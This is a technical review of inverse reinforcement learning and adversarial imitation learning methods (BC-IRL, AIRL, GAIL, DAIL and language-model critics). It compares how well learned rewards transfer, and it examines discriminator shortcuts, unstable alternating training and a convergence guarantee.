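The BC-IRL paper compared its method with four maximum-entropy methods: AIRL, guided cost learning, f-IRL (which matches the distribution of states that the expert visits) and an exact version that divides the plane into cells and computes the model's probabilities directly. These four learned X-shaped rewards, high along the demonstrations and uniformly low elsewhere. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal, which gives a useful direction from any point.

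They then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it for 5 million steps, as many as reward learning had taken. These policies started either from the old positions or from new, non-overlapping ones. The table gives the final distance to the goal, with standard errors over three runs.

| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
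| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

f-IRL shows the predicted pattern most clearly. Its reward trains a new policy well from the old starts and badly from the new ones, with the dynamics unchanged. AIRL's average shows the same pattern, but the error is larger than the average itself. The exact method does about equally badly in both settings, and guided cost learning already fails from the old starts, so new starting points can't be the cause there.

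The picture of the exact method's reward is better evidence than the method's score. The method has no discriminator and no lagging policy, but its reward still formed an X, so this kind of overfitting does not require approximations in the training loop.

However, the X-shaped reward is partly right. All four demonstrations end at the goal, so the arms of the X cross there. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps, it came within 0.08 of the goal. The reward was high at the goal but did not guide the policy toward it.

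Another of their experiments suggests that a correct reward can also fail this test. In a version with an obstacle, they wrote a reward by hand that the policy received only for reaching the goal, and the new policy got no closer to the goal. A second handwritten reward used a form of potential shaping, rewarding every reduction in distance, and it worked better than BC-IRL's. A score after a fixed number of steps therefore depends on how easy a reward is to learn from as well as whether it is correct, and some of BC-IRL's lead may come from good shaping. With the obstacle, that lead nearly disappears. From new starts, BC-IRL ended 0.79 from the goal and the exact method ended 0.83 from it.

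### Judging the reward by the policy it produces

BC-IRL replaces the likelihood with a different objective. The name comes from behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly to copy the expert's actions. BC-IRL uses the copying error to train the reward instead:

L(ψ) = E_D[ (π_θ'(s) − a)² ]

Here ψ stands for the reward network's weights, a is the expert's action in state s, and π_θ'(s) is the action that the policy outputs after one round of reinforcement learning on the current reward. In its simplest form, that round is

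θ' = θ + α E_π[ Σ_(k>t) γ^(k−t−1) R_ψ(s_k) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

where α is the learning rate. The update makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. The new policy weights θ' therefore depend on ψ, and the chain rule gives

dL/dψ = (dL/dθ') · (dθ'/dψ)

The reward for a state s_k that the policy visited strengthens the actions that led there. If strengthening them also brings the policy's outputs on the recorded states closer to the expert's actions, the reward for s_k goes up; otherwise it goes down. Since s_k can be any state the policy reaches while exploring, the reward gets a training signal far from the demonstrations, and that signal does not depend on whether s_k looks like an expert state. Far from the data, however, the signal relies on the policy network using the same weights everywhere, so that changing its behaviour at an unrecorded state also changes its behaviour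 at recorded ones.

Szot and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They made one policy update for each reward update and carried the policy over from round to round.

### Two robot tasks

In the first robot task, a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints has 20 steps to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a goal. Szot and colleagues trained the rewards on 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides. BC-IRL and AIRL learned the task with success rates of 100% and 96%. The researchers then enlarged the cube and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. For comparison, they also tested the old policies, along with policies from GAIL and behavioural cloning, on the new goals without further training.

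| Side of goal cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | GAIL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 37% | 35% |

The 0.40-metre cube has eight times the volume of the original, and AIRL's reward still works for 94% of goals in it, far more than AIRL's policy does. A pure lookup table could not generalize this way. In the largest cube, with about 21 times the original volume, AIRL's reward is no better than the policy. A smooth reward function would produce this pattern, because it would stay accurate only a limited distance beyond the data. When Szot and colleagues excluded the original region from the largest cube, the results hardly changed (78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL).

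With 100, 50, 25 and 5 demonstrations, AIRL succeeded on 38%, 40%, 48% and 42% of goals in the largest cube (the 38% is from a separate table, which differs slightly from the main one). Twenty times as much data made no clear difference, which counts against the simplest form of the memorization view, in which the network just needs more demonstrations. But the extra demonstrations all had goals in the same small cube, so they did not add coverage, and the results suggest that coverage matters more than quantity.

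The second task gives weaker support. A TriFinger robot has to move three fingertips to target positions, and the reward is learned from a single demonstration. With new starting positions, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended about 0.006 from the target and those trained on AIRL's about 0.012. But AIRL's policies already ended farther from the target before the starting positions changed, at 0.007 compared with 0.002 for BC-IRL's, and spreading the starting positions more widely made neither method worse.

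Szot and colleagues used state-only rewards for all the baselines in the point-mass task, and the general formula they give for AIRL's discriminator also has a reward that depends only on the state. For AIRL, they also trained a separate shaping network and discarded it before testing. The rewards still formed an X. Removing actions from the reward's input can keep the network from storing which action the expert took, but the network can still store where the expert went.

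### Classifying whole trajectories

The lookup table assigned one number to each trajectory. An early adversarial method, GAN-GCL, works in a similar way. Its discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, but it gives a single verdict on a whole trajectory instead of one for each state-action pair. Finn and colleagues had proposed the method in theory, and Fu and colleagues ran the first experiments with it. They found that such a discriminator "easily overfits" and gives the policy a poor learning signal. Their scores on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, were:

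| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

On Swimmer, GAN-GCL did about as well as random actions, which scored −11.5. One plausible reason is that it had few positive examples. A discriminator of whole trajectories gets only 50 positive examples from 50 demonstrations, and each has very many details that could identify it. If each demonstration lasts 1,000 steps, a discriminator of state-action pairs gets 50,000 positive examples, though many are similar.

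Overfitting may not be the only cause, however. Fu and colleagues also blame the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories, which would hurt learning even without memorization. They report no discriminator scores on held-out demonstrations, so readers cannot use the table to separate the two causes.

Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, had little capacity to memorize the demonstrations in their continuous-control experiments, because its reward term was a linear function and only its shaping term was a network. Their success in transferring rewards to an altered maze and an altered robot is therefore weak evidence about how a large reward network would behave.

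### Shortcut features

A discriminator can rely on a shortcut feature if that is easier than memorizing whole states. Such a feature separates the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour but has nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied these features in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. Their discriminators received no actions, so these results too concern rewards that depend only on what the agent observes.

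In one task, GAIL learned to lift a red cube with the arm, but it failed when Żołna and colleagues added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. It identified any episode that began with a different arrangement as the policy's, regardless of what the arm did.

Two checks support this diagnosis. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's score approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified new expert behaviour as the policy's. They also trained a version in which every episode began with block positions copied from a demonstration, which made the shortcut useless. The policy did much better with the same task, network and number of demonstrations.

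They even tested something close to the lookup table, a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame from the policy. The policy could still learn a little from this reward because its training data included the demonstrations. On plain lifting, the policy reached about half the score of their corrected method, but with the extra blocks it scored under 5 out of 200.

Shortcuts become more of a problem as the policy improves. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy arm from a human operator by its behaviour. Once the arm lifts the cube properly, its behaviour no longer distinguishes it from the operator, and the discriminator can improve only by relying on irrelevant differences. The policy does not control where the blocks start, so it can never match the expert on that feature. Żołna and colleagues add that general-purpose regularization cannot remove the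 shortcut, because the discriminator must be able to locate the blocks to judge the lifting.

Similar cues turn up in other settings:

- In *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert's and the agent's videos had different backgrounds, and a discriminator that received all the visual information gave the agent scores near zero.
- In *TW-CRL* (2025), the demonstrations placed the goal in one cell of a maze. GAIL's average return was 159 when training and testing used that cell, 60 when the goal could be in any of three cells, and 55 when it could be anywhere. A goal outside the demonstrated cell probably marked an episode as the policy's.
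- Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a robotic tabletop game. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy nearly always used its limit of 1.0. They suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. Its accuracy was only 55–60%, which is low for such an obvious cue, although they also froze the discriminator whenever it became too accurate on the policy's samples.

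A state-only reward might remove the speed cue, which lies in the action, but the other cues lie in the state. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) reports the same tendency for discriminators in general and proposes a penalty against it.

Reward networks can also learn shortcuts when they are trained without a discriminator. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained maximum-entropy reward networks for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. The state is 19 numbers that describe the gripper, the table, a laptop and a person. A preference such as keeping away from the laptop depends on only some of these numbers, but with few demonstrations the network also responded to the others.

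Hwang and colleagues then added random noise to the irrelevant numbers and penalized the network if its reward changed. In a test on a real arm, they used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories. The penalty reduced the loss of true reward from bad picks by 59.4% when they supplied the correct list of irrelevant numbers, and by 44.8% when a language model drew up the list from the user's instruction. In simulation, the network without the penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. The list gives the network extra information about the task, so not all of the gain comes from undoing overfitting, but much of what the original network had learned from irrelevant inputs was evidently harmful.

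### Blaming the reuse instead of the reward

One can accept these results and still deny that the training went wrong. The objective only requires the policy to match the expert, and it often does in the source environment, as with AIRL's 96% success rate on the original Fetch goals. An agent trained on the lookup table with a large R would copy the data faithfully, reproducing each of the 10 demonstrations about a tenth of the time. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) makes this point about GAIL, whose rewards may not correspond to any true reward but can still be used to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. On this view, the mistake is to use a reward for something other than the imitation it was fitted for.

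This defence is fair for GAIL, since Ho and Ermon only set out to learn a policy. It is also reasonable for goals far outside the demonstrated region, where the recordings contain no direct evidence of what the expert would do. It is less convincing for AIRL, which Fu and colleagues designed to produce reusable rewards.

BC-IRL is also evidence against the defence. It too aims to match the expert, yet from the same 100 demonstrations it learned a reward that worked for more than twice as many goals in the largest cube. Matching the expert therefore does not have to produce a reward that is high only near the recordings.

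The defence also does not cover the extra blocks in Żołna and colleagues' experiments, because nobody had moved that reward to a new environment or frozen it for later use. The discriminator rejected new demonstrations of the same task, and the policy it was training mostly failed to lift the cube.

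## The view that the alternating training is at fault

Neither ambiguity nor memorization explains one result from Szot and colleagues' point-mass task. The policy trained alongside the guided cost learning reward ended 0.00 from the goal, but a new policy trained on the same reward after they froze it ended 2.07 away, with the same starting positions and dynamics. Ambiguity can't cause this, because every reward consistent with the expert trains a good policy in the source environment. Memorization shouldn't cause it either, because a memorized reward is high along the demonstrations, and the original starting positions lie on them.

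The third explanation is that the problem lies in the training loop, which alternately updates the reward and the policy, each based on the other. A run can therefore move the policy step by step to the expert's behaviour without ever producing a reward that would train another policy to behave that way. If so, the saved reward should depend on when training stops and on the schedule of updates, even if the data and the network stay the same.

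### A game that goes in circles

The smallest example has one number for the reward and one for the policy. The policy picks points on a line, with average position m, and the expert's average position is 0. The reward is r(x) = θx, so a positive θ favours points to the right and a negative θ points to the left. The likelihood gradient for θ is the expert's average x minus the policy's, which is −m. The policy's average reward is θm, so its gradient is θ. With step size η, the updates are

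θ ← θ − ηm

m ← m + ηθ

The only resting point is θ = 0, m = 0, where the policy matches the expert. But if both numbers change at the same time, the squared distance from that point after one step is

(θ − ηm)² + (m + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + m²)

With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, which is about 0.5% a step, or 64% in 100 steps. The pair circles the resting point roughly once every 63 steps and spirals outward. Starting with the policy at 1 and no reward:

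| Step | Policy m | Reward θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 |

At steps 16 and 47 the policy almost matches the expert, so an engineer who looked only at its behaviour might stop training at either step. A new policy trained on the reward saved at step 16, which is −1.08x, would move left without end, while one trained on the reward saved at step 47 would move right. Guided cost learning's scores fit the same pattern of a good policy and a useless reward, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that a rotation caused it.

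A smaller step size slows the spiral but never turns it inward. If the policy update uses the new θ, the spiral stops growing, but the policy and θ keep circling and never converge.

Adding a penalty of θ²/2 to the reward's objective changes its update to θ ← θ − η(m + θ). The distance now shrinks by about 4.6% a step on average, and less than 1% remains after 100 steps. However, the pair settles at θ = 0, where the reward gives every point the same score. If the expert's average position is 1 instead of 0, m settles at 1 but θ still settles at 0, so the final reward contains no information about where the expert was.

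The penalty can go on the policy instead. Suppose the policy receives a penalty of m²/2 for straying from a fixed reference policy centred on 0, and the expert is at 1. The updates become θ ← θ + η(1 − m) and m ← m + η(θ − m). The distance shrinks at the same average rate of 4.6%, but the resting point is now m = 1, θ = 1. A new policy trained on r(x) = x with the same penalty also ends at 1, so this reward is usable. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning relies on a similar trade-off. In both cases, the expert's behaviour reveals a reward because the modelled agent gives something up to collect it. The agent gives up randomness in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and closeness to the reference policy here.

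Real reward networks and policies have far more than two numbers, so the game shows only that alternating updates can fail to converge, not how often they do.

### Why GAIL's reward fades

GAIL's ideal end point resembles θ = 0 because every state-action pair earns the same reward, log 2 (about 0.69). A new policy trained on this constant reward could learn only to make episodes last longer, if its actions can affect their length.

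The signal weakens before training reaches that point. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained language models with a similar game, in which a critic labels each answer as the expert's or the policy's. They point out that when the policy is optimal, the critic can do no better than chance. If the policy receives a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer as the expert's and 0 otherwise, equally good answers are then rewarded at random. Updates based on this noise can move the policy away from the expert again.

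AIRL avoids the uninformative end point in theory, because the policy term in its discriminator leaves f equal to the expert's log-probabilities. The reward that the policy receives, f − log π, is 0 everywhere at that point, just as uninformative as GAIL's constant. But the engineer saves f, not f − log π. (As the swapped actions showed, an unrestricted f is still not transferable.)

Some recent work uses the name AIRL for a version without the policy term. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) lists AIRL's reward as log(ρ_E / ρ_π) and estimates it with an ordinary classifier. In theory, this makes no difference to training the policy, because f − log π equals the same log ratio when the discriminator is optimal. It matters for anyone who wants to keep the reward, because the log ratio goes to 0 everywhere as the policy approaches the expert.

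### Discriminators that are too strong, too weak or out of date

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), can be written as log(1 + D/(1 − D)), where D/(1 − D) is the odds that a state-action pair came from the expert. If the discriminator is much stronger than the policy, these odds are tiny for everything the policy does. If the policy then improves enough to triple the odds from 0.001 to 0.003, its reward rises from about 0.001 to 0.003, an increase that is easily lost in the noise of training.

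The log ratio avoids this problem, because tripling the odds always adds log 3, or about 1.1. But it has no lower limit, and both it and GAIL's reward grow without bound as D approaches 1. GAIL's reward is 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 13.8 at D = 0.999999, so a few state-action pairs can dominate a batch even if the discriminator's confidence comes from an irrelevant cue.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) warn that updating the discriminator only once per policy update leaves it under-trained. The reward is then noisy, and the policy can exploit its errors before the next updates correct them.

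Even a well-balanced discriminator keeps changing, and so does the reward it provides. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the value network, to predict future reward, and use its predictions to evaluate actions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, raising the reward by 0.1 everywhere raises the value of every state by 10 in a task that never ends. The best policy does not change, but the value network has to relearn its predictions. Until it does, its errors differ from state to state, which can make some actions wrongly appear better than others. Methods that keep the reward fixed avoid this problem.

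### A search for better reward formulas

Chirra and colleagues separate two steps that most methods treat as one. The discriminator first estimates the log ratio ℓ = log(ρ_E / ρ_π), and a reward-assignment function then turns ℓ into a reward. Most earlier attempts to stabilize training changed the first step, but they kept the discriminator and searched for a better reward-assignment function.

They started from four known formulas and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. They trained a policy with each candidate on Space Invaders from Minatar, a set of simplified Atari games, and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the expert. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

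r(ℓ) = ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

They call the resulting method DAIL. The table compares its reward with those of the four starting formulas.

| Method | Formula | ℓ = −2 (D = 0.12) | ℓ = 0 (D = 0.5) | ℓ = 2 (D = 0.88) | ℓ = 5 (D = 0.993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 5.01 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
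| FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 | −742 |
| DAIL | above | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

FAIRL performed poorly on both sets of tasks, probably because its reward falls steeply on the right. AIRL and GAIL-heuristic did badly on the Minatar games, where episodes can end early. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods give mostly negative rewards. For example, an agent that expects −0.5 per step is better off losing at once than playing another ten steps for a total of −5. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on simulated robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. The sign of the reward can therefore affect the result even if the discriminator is equally accurate.

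On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four other formulas. Tasks that the search had not used are a fairer test, and each had ten demonstrations and 16 runs per method. DAIL beat all four formulas on two other MinAtar games. On five simulated robots, it had the best mean score, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. It also beat GAIL when the reinforcement learning algorithm was changed.

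Chirra and colleagues explain the gain with the log ratios seen during training. Most lie between −1 and 0, with a tail near −2 that they associate with almost random behaviour. In that tail, DAIL's reward is almost zero, while GAIL's is still 0.13, nearly a fifth of its reward for matching the expert. They also suggest that keeping the reward between 0 and 1 helps. That can't be the whole explanation, because sigmoid(ℓ) and ½(tanh(ℓ) + 1) have the same bounds, and both did worse than their product when tested separately.

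These results support the view that the learning signal itself matters, since the methods shared the same discriminator design and settings. But DAIL's advantage depends on the rest of the training loop. Without discriminator regularization, GAIL averaged 0.85 over three Minatar games and DAIL averaged 0.80, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. Chirra and colleagues also evaluated only the policies trained in the loop. DAIL's reward becomes a constant 0.25 when the policy matches the expert, so it is no more useful than GAIL's for training a new policy.

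### A critic that can declare a tie

Language models have become useful for studying this kind of training because expert answers are plentiful and there is often no program that can check new ones. Cai and colleagues used small open models from the Qwen2.5 series as the policy, which gets a question, reasons in text and gives an answer. The demonstrations contain the expert's answers but not the reasoning behind them.

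To reduce the noise near the end of training, they gave their critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic also reasoned in text, then picked the answer it thought was the expert's or declared a tie. On maths problems, it received 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should only choose if it is more than 55% sure. The policy received 1 if the critic picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie. If the two answers are equally good, a guessing critic would give the policy 0 or 1 at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A tie gives it 0.6 every time, which removes the noise but leaves the reward uninformative.

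Cai and colleagues also drew half of the critic's examples from a replay buffer, a store of the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the critic's own reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. They attribute this to the policy cycling through a set of tricks as the critic lost the ability to detect the old ones. Eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. This is the closest evidence here for the rotating game in a large network.

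They removed other parts one at a time as well, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic gets one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers | 35.7% |

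Removing the buffer reduced performance the most, leaving the method no better than plain fine-tuning. The standard errors are about 1.9 points, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain. These errors come from resampling the test problems, so they leave out variation between training runs, which can be large in adversarial training.

The two-number game shows why a buffer needs a flexible reward. A single θ can mark either the left or the right as wrong, but not both, whereas a network that has examples of past policies on both sides can give the middle the highest score. A buffer also changes where an ordinary discriminator ends up. Suppose that half of its negative examples come from past policies and the current policy already matches the expert. The discriminator's best output is then 1/1.5, or 0.67, for behaviour that past policies never showed, and 1/6, or 0.17, for behaviour that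 they showed nine times as often as the expert. So the reward still separates expert behaviour from old mistakes, but it also gives the policy a reason to stop matching the expert and do more of whatever past policies did too little of.

The complete method worked well. On an arithmetic puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, it solved 54.4% of test problems, compared with 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers and 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning. On DeepMath with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for the version with a checking program and 49.3% for the best alternative without one.

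Cai and colleagues also used the finished critic to choose among 16 answers the policy wrote to each DeepMath problem. Choosing by knockout tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. So the finished critic could do more than respond to the latest policy, although choosing among a trained policy's answers is easier than training a policy from scratch.

Training on poetry was less stable. The rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated, and so did the score on held-out prompts, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may score very different answers highest at different training steps. They leave open whether the oscillations are harmful or occur because a prompt has many good poems. An engineer who saves the critic still has to choose a training step to take it from. Cai and colleagues chose the policies they tested by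 validation performance, using checked answers for maths and another model's judgement for poems. Someone with only demonstrations would not have these measures to choose by.

### A score for every token

Fanconi and colleagues wanted a reward for each step of the reasoning, and their demonstrations included the expert's worked solutions. Their discriminator scores individual tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. They compared a sparse reward that scores only the last token, an interval reward that scores every fifteenth token and a dense reward that scores every token. All three versions trained the policy on the average score of each solution.

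To guard against instability, they clipped extreme rewards and trained the discriminator alone for 250 steps before the policy started to learn. They then updated the discriminator three times for each policy update. It drew its examples from a buffer of the 50 most recent batches. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Sparse reward | Interval reward | Dense reward |
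|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

With the sparse reward, all three models came within about three points of what they achieved when a program checked their answers. The dense reward made little difference for Qwen3-4B but failed badly for Qwen2.5-7B, even though Fanconi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. On another benchmark, they found that the learned reward could keep rising without a lasting gain in accuracy. This was more common with denser rewards.

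However, the dense reward from the failed run could still help pick correct solutions and locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from the failed policy and used the reward to pick one, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%. They also inserted a single error into correct solutions, and the sharpest drop in the reward was within one token of the error 47.6% of the time, 36 points above chance. This test was relatively easy because the discriminator had trained on similar artificial errors. The results support the idea that a reward can contain useful information that the training loop fails to pass on to the policy.

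Fanconi and colleagues blame the collapse on token-level training, which amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. A simpler explanation is the way tokens are labelled, which a better schedule of updates would not fix. Every token in a wrong solution counts as a negative example, including those in the correct steps before the error, so the same correct step can be positive in one solution and negative in another.

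Two of their other experiments also suggest that the schedule is only part of the problem. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% across six clipping settings, and it was 58% with no clipping. Exploding rewards therefore mattered little here, perhaps because the policy's algorithm already rescales the rewards of each group of solutions.

In the second, they changed how the examples were labelled. At first they labelled all expert solutions positive and all policy solutions negative, as GAIL does, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached 31% accuracy. When they also labelled the policy's solutions positive if the final answer agreed with the expert's, accuracy rose to 56%, and the correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Before the change, the discriminator could succeed by recognizing the expert's style, which is the shortcut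 problem that Żołna and colleagues found with robots.

This change also affects the end point of training. The reward is AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) without the policy term, so with ordinary labels it would fade to 0 as the policy came to match the expert. Here the negative examples include wrong answers and deliberately corrupted expert solutions, which remain distinguishable from the expert's solutions however good the policy gets. But for maths problems, comparing a final answer with the expert's correct one is close to checking answers with a program, so the method uses more than imitation.

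### Stable training and poor play

A smooth training run can still produce a poor policy, so instability is not the whole problem. Sohm and colleagues saw this when they trained GAIL for about 5 million steps on their tabletop game, in which two players move pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%. These are close to the values for pure guessing (0.693 and 50%), which theory predicts when the policy matches the expert.

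The policy did not match the expert. It drifted toward the centre of the board and ended about 20% of its episodes by driving its own peg into the goal. A policy trained by behavioural cloning did the same in about 16% of episodes, though each figure comes from a single trained policy.

Sohm and colleagues then tested the discriminator on recorded expert states, changing only the distance between peg and ball. The score fell steadily with distance, so the discriminator had learned something true about good play. But the logit varied only between 0.00 and 0.09, which gives a reward between 0.69 and 0.74 under GAIL's formula, so the agent had little incentive to go after the ball.

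They do not claim that this narrow range caused the poor play, because the expert and the policy differed in speed. A strong discriminator could have used that difference to separate the two almost perfectly, so the near-chance accuracy was misleading. An output of about ½ can mean that the policy has succeeded or that the discriminator has learned too little, and the loss curve looks the same in both cases. Fanconi and colleagues likewise treat accuracy near 50% as a good sign only if the policy's answers are also improving.

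### What a convergence guarantee requires

The loop does not always converge, but Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, give what they describe as the first convergence guarantee for a single loop with a neural network reward. Earlier results assumed either a reward linear in its features or an accurate value function at every step.

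Their algorithm alternates between a Q-network and a reward network. In each round, it updates the Q-network once under the current reward and sets the policy to be proportional to exp Q. It then samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the policy, and moves the reward along the difference between its gradients on the two trajectories. Over K rounds, the reward's step size is proportional to K^(−σ) and the Q-network's to K^(−3/4). With σ = 0.8, for example, the reward moves more slowly than the Q-network that has to follow it.

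The theorem bounds two averages over the K rounds. One is the largest gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and those of the noisy-optimal policy for the current reward. The other is the squared gradient of the likelihood, which is zero when the reward has stopped improving. Both bounds shrink at a rate of K^(−1/8), apart from an error that disappears as the networks get wider. In theory, then, the policy catches up with the changing reward, but very slowly, since halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

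The assumptions are strong:

- Both networks have two layers, and training changes only the first. In the limit of infinite width, such a network behaves like a linear function of fixed random features.
- There are finitely many actions, and under every policy the environment forgets its starting state at an exponential rate.
- The Q-network stays within a fixed distance of its initial weights, and a further condition ensures that repeated updates under a fixed reward would lead to a single solution.
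- The states and actions that come up are spread out enough not to concentrate in a few directions.

Under these conditions the likelihood becomes concave in the reward's weights as the width goes to infinity, so a reward that has stopped improving is the best the network can achieve. Zhang and colleagues also bound the effect of having few demonstrations, on the assumption that the true reward of one action is already known. With N expert trajectories and networks of width m, the learned reward's likelihood is within ε of the true reward's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

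N ≥ 2 log(2/δ) / (ε² m² (1 − γ)²)

The number of trajectories given by the bound falls as the network gets wider. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, it is about 18 at a width of 64 and less than one at a width of 1,000. No practical reward network can learn a task from less than one demonstration, so the bound is not useful for estimating how much data an engineer needs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recover the true reward, but the inequality concerns only the likelihood. In the swapped-actions example, all three rewards had the same likelihood. An anchor action, whose reward is taken as known, helps only if that reward is correct.

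Their experiments used a practical variant with finite networks and the standard soft actor-critic algorithm. They made one small update to the reward after every ten episodes of policy training. With a single demonstration on a simulated two-legged walker, the policy scored 5,182, compared with 1,023 for GAIL and 5,344 for the expert. It also beat GAIL on the other three robots. They left AIRL out because it did consistently badly despite extensive tuning. Updating the reward slowly may have helped, but the methods also differ in their objectives and code. The scores are also for policies trained alongside the reward.

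## Whether a reward that sees only the state is enough

If the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined, one possible repair is to restrict the rewards that the network can express, so that fewer of them fit. Fu and colleagues did this by giving the reward network only the state as input. Such a network can reward the agent for being in a particular state, but not for going left at the wall, because its input does not include the direction the agent chose.

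### Splitting the discriminator in two

AIRL's discriminator still needs some information about the action, because at the ideal end point f equals the soft advantage log π(a | s). Gleave and Toyer point out that this is so even when the true reward depends only on the state. The shaping term in the full version of AIRL supplies that information:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The action affects f only through the next state s', and the engineer still keeps only g. If every action has a certain outcome and the true reward is r(s), the soft advantage is

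log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

The two formulas have the same form, so they agree if g is the true reward and h is the soft value function.

In the swapped-actions example, action a leads from S to X and action b leads from S to Y, with log-probabilities of −0.34 and −1.24. These differ by 0.9, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the formula for f gives that difference only if h(X) − h(Y) = 1. X and Y each have a single action, which has log-probability 0 and ends the episode, so g(X) − g(Y) must also be 1, which is the true difference in reward. After the swap, an agent trained on g reaches X 71% of the time, compared with 29% for an agent trained on the reward from unrestricted AIRL.

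### Why all successors must share one potential

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their first theorem concerns true and learned rewards that both depend only on the state and produce the same noisy-optimal policy in the source environment. If the source dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition", the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

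The dynamics satisfy the condition if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked directly if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. They are also linked if a chain of direct links connects them.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same noisy-optimal policy differ only by shaping under the source dynamics:

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s') | s, a] − Φ(s)

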